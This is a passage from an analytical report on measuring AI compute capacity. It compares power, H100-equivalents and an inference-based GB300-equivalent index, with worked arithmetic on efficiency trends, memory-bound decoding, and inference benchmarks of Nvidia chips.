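The rule is exact for any two dates if both power figures cover the same equipment, but only approximate for trends fitted separately. In the paper, 2.0 × 1.34 is 2.7, slightly more than the measured 2.5. The paper also gives a doubling time of 13 months for power, which is 1.9-fold growth a year and makes the product 2.5.

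| Series | Capacity | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.34× |
| Largest single site, since 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| OpenAI's fleet, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× | 1.33× |
| Dean's forecast, 2024 to 2027 | 2.3× | 1.9× | 1.2× |

Power grows at very different rates in these series, while efficiency improves at about the same rate in the three that describe real hardware. Most buyers choose from the same few generations of chips, but they differ widely in how fast they can add sites.

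If efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, a gigawatt of new hardware provides about 4.3 times (1.34⁵) as much computing capacity as a gigawatt built five years earlier. Over the trend's 90% interval, the factor ranges from 3.1 to 6.0. A gigawatt of facility power filled with hardware like Abilene's in 2026 provides about 0.9 million H100e. At the trend rate, a gigawatt filled with new hardware in 2031 would provide about 3.8 million.

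This gain has to come from new chips. In the paper, better cooling and power supply improved efficiency by less than 5% a year, and at a PUE of 1.10, eliminating all remaining overhead would add only another 10%. The gain comes in steps when a new generation of chips ships, so the rate for a single year can be far from 1.34.

### What a forecast in gigawatts leaves open

Forecasts of similar power capacity can imply different amounts of computing. Dean expected the leading AI company to need about 10 GW in December 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is "low double-digit" gigawatts, so Dean's power figure looks plausible. But in Dean's forecast, 10 GW supports 15 to 20 million H100e, whereas 10 GW of facility power with Abilene's hardware would support 8.8 million.

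Europe 2031 forecasts the world's AI capacity only in gigawatts, because governments have to plan for the grid. It forecasts growth from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model had projected 435 GW by 2030. The newer forecast is lower because of a shortage of the lithography machines that make advanced chips.

The number of H100e in 370 GW depends on when owners add the power and whether they replace old chips. The table assumes that power grows by a constant factor for five years, and that new hardware starts at Abilene's efficiency in 2026 and improves 1.34-fold a year. It also converts 85 GW, starting from 26 GW. The 85 GW figure is the midpoint of the 70 to 100 GW that other forecasts support for 2030.

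| Power after five years | At the 2025 stock's efficiency | New chips added, old ones kept | All chips replaced with the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 GW | 65M H100e | 136M H100e | 243M H100e |
| 370 GW | 247M H100e | 766M H100e | 1,060M H100e |

Treating growth in gigawatts as growth in computing would understate the result by a factor of two to four. Whether owners replace old chips matters more when power grows slowly, because old chips then take up a larger share of the power. The 766 million would become about 630 million if efficiency improved 1.26-fold a year, and about 880 million if it improved 1.4-fold a year.

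By the same rule, if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030 and efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, power would have to grow 1.87-fold a year. AI data centers would then need 540 to 650 GW at the end of 2030, more than six times the middle of the forecast range of 70 to 100 GW. Either growth in computing capacity will slow considerably or those power forecasts are far too low. A slowdown seems more likely because new sites and grid connections take a long time to build.

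The size of a slowdown also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 describes annual growth falling from 3.4-fold historically to about 2.2-fold today, but doesn't specify whether both rates refer to power. The 3.4 is close to Epoch AI's 3.3-fold trend in H100e. If the 3.4 is also in H100e, it corresponds to about 2.5-fold growth in power, and most of the apparent fall to 2.2 comes from the change of unit.

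Measuring capacity in gigawatts also distorts comparisons between countries that use different chips. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI capacity at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. The average H100e in China therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power as one elsewhere. Power per H100e differs by the same ratio between Huawei's Horinger campus and Colossus 2. While this efficiency gap lasts, a forecast of China's share in gigawatts would overstate its share of computing capacity.

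## Capacity to run models: an index in GB300-equivalents

H100-equivalents rate a chip by its peak arithmetic speed. This suits training, which is usually limited by arithmetic, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress. Inference, or running a finished model for users, often depends more on how fast chips can read their memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI therefore introduced the GB300-equivalent, which rates chips by the inference work they can do. A GB300 is worth about 25 H100s in this unit, compared with 2.5 by peak arithmetic speed.

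### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for them in a cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the request's whole cache from memory.

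Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the times for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200s. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes. Each pass can serve many requests at once. For B requests, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

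arithmetic = 1.5 × B

memory reads = 869 + 0.5 × B

The chips can do arithmetic for some requests while they read memory for others, so the longer of the two times sets the pace:

| Requests at once | Arithmetic | Memory reads | Output tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 870 ms | 1,150 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 16% |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 100% |
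| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 100% |

Below about 870 requests, memory speed limits how much text a chip can produce, so doubling its operations per second would not increase output. Above that number, arithmetic is the limit, and extra requests only slow down everyone's answers. Longer prompts need more arithmetic, so with 25,000-token prompts arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 requests.

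Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI estimates from 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, although the bandwidth figure also reflects time spent moving data between chips. After these losses, and with some common software techniques, a GB200 rack would produce about 400,000 tokens a second.

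On the same assumptions, all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token prompts, but only 0.5 billion in response to 128,000-token prompts. Much of this 40-fold difference comes from counting only the output. With the prompts included, the totals are 180 billion and 65 billion tokens a second, less than a threefold difference. A capacity in tokens per second is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt length and which tokens are counted.

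### What an H20 is worth

Nvidia's H20, its chip for China, is rated at only 0.15 H100e. But its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. It should therefore be about 1.2 times as fast as an H100 at decoding when memory is the limit, and about 0.15 times as fast at reading prompts. Its value for a given job depends on how an H100 would divide its time between the two stages. If the stages run one after the other, the results are:

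| Share of an H100's time spent on prompts | One H20 is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 H100s |
| 10% | 0.70 H100s |
| 50% | 0.27 H100s |
| All | 0.15 H100s |

The choice of measure matters for estimates of China's capacity. In the worked example of Nvidia's 2024 sales, H20s made up 4% of the computing power but about a quarter of the memory bandwidth, so a total in H100e greatly understates how much text those chips can generate.

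The H200 is a milder case. It counts as one H100e, but IFP says its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference.

For a long time, operations per second also grew faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that operations per chip doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, a pattern engineers call the memory wall. A measure of capacity based on operations per second therefore overstates how fast the capacity to generate text grew in those years. More recently, total bandwidth across all chips has grown faster than total operations per second. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and total operations 3.4-fold.

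### The Inference Performance Index

Bandwidth alone would be a poor replacement for operations, because it doesn't account for prompt processing, memory size or the links between chips. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced the Inference Performance Index, a model of how much work each chip could do on a fixed set of agentic workloads. The index accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, calling software tools along the way, and at each step the model must process a growing record of the work so far.

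According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index distinguishes three quantities. Concurrency is the number of requests a chip serves at once, output speed is the tokens per second one request receives, and throughput is the total tokens per second the chip produces. Higher concurrency usually raises throughput and lowers output speed, so comparing two chips' throughput is fair only if both give users acceptable speed.

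With the reference chip, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack, set to 1, the published ratios give these scores:

| Chip | By 8-bit operations | By the index |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | About 1 | 0.53 |
| H100 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The B300 and GB300 use the same silicon. Their scores differ because fast links connect GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight.

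The figures for Kimi K2.6 show how such large gaps can arise. In AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recorded coding sessions, the median request has 142,000 tokens of input. The cache for one such request would take up about 5 GB. With 80 GB of memory per H100 and 288 GB per B300 or GB300, the calculation is:

| | 8 H100s | 8 B300s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 2,300 GB | 20,700 GB |
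| Left after loading 500 GB of weights | 140 GB | 1,800 GB | 20,200 GB |
| Long requests held per chip | 3.5 | 45 | 56 |
| Time to read the weights once | 19 ms | 8 ms | 0.9 ms |

A GB300 could hold 16 times as many long requests as an H100, mainly because the model's weights fill most of the H100 server's memory. The H100s would also need at least 19 milliseconds per token to read the weights, so no user could get more than about 54 tokens a second. Each chip in the large GB300 rack reads only a small part of the weights, which leaves more of its bandwidth for the requests. This calculation is much simpler than the index and uses only one model, but it shows why a ratio of 25 is plausible for chips whose arithmetic speeds differ by a factor of 2.5.

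### Why capacity to run agents grew faster than operations

Cumulative chip sales have grown much faster when measured by this index than by a count of operations. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total capacity to run agents, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months and capacity for 8-bit operations about every nine.

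The extra growth comes largely from a shift to newer chips, which the index rates far above the old ones. About 1.5 million GB300s had been sold by the end of 2025. The 4.3 million Hoppers in Epoch AI's sales model through October 2025 count as only about 0.17 million GB300-equivalents, if they all score like an H100. The Hoppers have slightly more capacity when measured by operations, at 4.3 million H100e compared with 3.8 million for the GB300s.

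A simplified stock with only two kinds of chips can reproduce the gap. Suppose that all Blackwells do ten times as much agentic work per H100e as all other chips, which is the ratio between the GB300's 25 and its 2.5. The average work per H100e is then:

1 + 9 × Blackwells' share of the stock's operations

If Blackwells' share of the stock was 30% in mid-2025 and 62% in mid-2026, the average rose from 3.7 to 6.6, or 1.77-fold, and 2.6 × 1.77 is 4.6. These shares are assumptions, but they fit the sales data, in which Blackwells made up about 43% of the stock at the end of 2025. The example treats Google's and Amazon's chips like H100s, which may understate their capacity.

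Li expects growth to slow from this pace, and the same example shows why that is likely. The share of Blackwells can't exceed 100%, so the average can rise from 6.6 to at most 10. Even if every chip sold in the year to mid-2027 were a GB300, and total operations again grew 2.6-fold a year, capacity to run agents would grow only 3.4-fold that year and 2.8-fold the next. Another jump would require a new generation that again improves inference much more than arithmetic, which Nvidia says its Rubin chips do.

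In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the output of the world's Blackwell chips would grow only as fast as operations, at 3.4-fold a year. That projection started from Blackwell racks, so it probably missed the gain from replacing Hoppers, which accounts for most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6.

### One machine, many speeds

The index is a calculation, whereas benchmarks measure the output of models running on real machines. MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses coding and office tasks performed by agents. The context in a long session can grow from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000. The table shows three results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from the first round, published in November 2026. The middle row, from NVIDIA (2026), is for 32 chips running the model Kimi K3. The other two rows are from Nexithon Technologies.

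| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Tokens per second ÷ requests | 90% of answers start within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 s |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 4.7 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 s |

The same type of system therefore produces between 800 and 49,000 tokens a second, a 61-fold range, depending on how many requests it handles. Going from 1,024 requests to 1,536 adds 18% to total output but almost doubles the wait for an answer to start. Speed per user can also be calculated in more than one way. In the middle row, dividing total output by requests gives 40 tokens a second, but the benchmark reports an average of 50.4 for that run.

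NVIDIA compares that GB300 run with a provisional Vera Rubin result, and credits Vera Rubin with over ten times the throughput per kilowatt at 50 tokens a second or more per user. The GB300 run used 48 chips and 60 kW to serve 48 requests, producing 2,210 tokens a second. The Vera Rubin run used 32 chips and 101 kW. Vera Rubin's throughput was 11 times the GB300's per kilowatt and 28 times per chip.

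A small change in the required speed can reverse the ranking of two chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token prompts. At 75 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's B200 produced 255 tokens a second per chip and the newer B300 produced 247, or 3% less. At 100 tokens a second per user, the figures are 117 for the B200 and 193 for the B300, which puts the B300 65% ahead. Part of the difference may come from software, since the best results for the two chips used different programs. The choice of model matters even more. On the smaller MiniMax M3, the B200 produced 685 tokens a second at 100 tokens a second per user, almost six times its output on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

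AgentX is meant to resemble real use. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced the original text with synthetic text but kept the length and timing of every request (*AgentX Benchmark Datasets*). The benchmark replays these requests for an hour with different numbers of agents. A fast system gets further through the sessions than a slow one, so the two can end up doing slightly different work. Because the text is synthetic, AgentX also can't measure the quality of the answers.

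Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, argue that tests with fixed prompt and answer lengths give an inaccurate picture, because agents now dominate commercial inference and reuse most of their context. In AgentX, over 95% of the input is typically already in a cache. The median request has 142,000 tokens, of which only about 7,000 need processing if the system has kept the cache. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested what happens when the system runs out of room for the cache. On eight B300s that kept caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage raised output per chip 3.7-fold, according to the companies' figures, as reported by Nexithon Technologies.

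Other software changes have effects of similar size. Nvidia claims it raised the GB300's throughput on one model 2.7-fold in six months without changing the hardware (The Decoder, *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*). doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) claims three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on the same B200s. The company says this makes them faster than any comparable published GB300 setup. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) notes that software changes every day, while hardware improves in yearly steps.

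### How much better is a Blackwell than a Hopper?

Estimates of the gap between the two generations show how much depends on the test:

| Measure | Comparison | Blackwell's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | GB300 and H100, per chip | 2.5× |
| Inference Performance Index | GB300 and H100, per chip | About 25× |
| Nvidia's claim, AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200, per megawatt | Up to 15× |
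| Nvidia's claim, AgentX with Kimi K3 | GB300 and H200, per megawatt | Up to 80× |
| Nvidia's claim, AgentPerf | GB300 and Hopper, per megawatt | Up to 20× |
| IFP's estimate | Blackwell and H200, per dollar | About 1× to 5× |

The index agrees fairly well with two of Nvidia's three claims. A GB300 needs about 2,216 watts of IT power and an H100 about 1,454, so a ratio of 25 per chip is about 16 per megawatt. Nvidia gives 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 20 on AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many agents a system can serve.

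The 80 for Kimi K3 probably has more to do with the model's size. It has 2.8 trillion weights, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and a server with eight H200s has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the model has to be spread over at least two servers, with slower links between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, fits in one.

IFP got its much lower figures by examining an earlier Nvidia claim that Blackwell was 30 times better than the H200 at inference. It objected that Nvidia had run the H200 with 8-bit models although the chip can also store weights in 4 bits, had chosen work that benefits from large groups of linked chips, and had ignored the H200's lower price. Price explains only a small part of the difference from the index, because adjusting for it (about $43,000 for a GB300 and $28,200 for an H100) lowers the index's ratio only from 25 to 16. IFP also compared Blackwell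 with the H200, which has more memory than the H100 used in the index, and assumed in December 2025 that most work doesn't need large groups of chips. If agents with long contexts now make up most of the work, the index is closer to current use, but IFP's range may still hold for short chats.

### The case for measuring delivered work

The best argument for a unit like the GB300-equivalent is that it measures what buyers of inference chips want. An operator that replaced 25 H100s with one GB300 would lose 90% of its capacity in H100e but could serve about as many agents. A unit of delivered work is also the only kind that can be compared with demand. Epoch AI estimates that token use has been growing about tenfold a year, and a total in H100e can't show how far supply is falling behind.

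Operations are also becoming a less reliable guide as chip designs diverge. Hopper and Blackwell have similar ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth, but comparisons with the H20 were misleading because its ratio differs. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the best ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and memory size vary widely between agent workloads, and that hardware is becoming more specialized in response. Its example is Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip intended for reading long prompts, which has a high H100e rating but is a poor choice for decoding. A fleet that pairs it with chips built for decoding could deliver much more than another fleet with the same H100e, or much less if the owner bought the two types in the wrong proportions.

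The unit's weakness is that it depends on a workload that changes as models change. In the simple memory calculation, a GB300 held 16 times as many long requests as an H100. For a model that needs only 100 GB for its weights, with the same cache per request, the ratio falls to about 4 because the H100 server has far more memory left over. An index based on last year's models would therefore have given older chips higher scores. If Epoch AI updates the workload as models change, every chip's score may change, including those of chips sold years ago. But if the workload stays fixed, the index will gradually stop representing the models people run.

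Software gains pose a similar problem. A 2.7-fold gain in six months would be more than sevenfold in a year if it continued, faster than any of the hardware growth rates. Including such gains would raise the index even in a year when nobody bought a chip. Excluding them makes the unit more stable, but it then no longer measures the work that chips deliver. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, rejects single-number rankings. It maps cost, speed and accuracy for each kind of work, because "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same".

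Plans are even harder to state in GB300-equivalents than existing fleets, because the total depends on which chips are installed. Ten gigawatts of IT power could run 4.5 million GB300s. If Rubin chips do eleven times as much work per kilowatt, as in the MLPerf comparison, the same power would provide about 50 million GB300-equivalents. In H100e, estimates for a 10 GW plan differ by only a factor of 2.4 between Blackwells and the hardware projected for 2028.

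Operations per second therefore remain the most useful single number for most comparisons over time. They come from a specification that chip designers usually publish before a product ships, they don't change when software improves, and they can be calculated as easily for chips from 2019 as for those from 2026. Real workloads fall short of the specified peak, and *Transformative AI and Compute* ranks this among the most important caveats. But many of the losses affect all chips, so they distort a ratio between two chips less than an estimate of either chip's output.

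Arithmetic also matters more for inference than comparing the GB300 with the H100 suggests. It is the bottleneck for long uncached prompts and for any rack that serves enough requests at once. Epoch AI expects whichever grows more slowly, arithmetic or bandwidth, to determine the long-run growth of inference capacity, and its figures have arithmetic growing more slowly.
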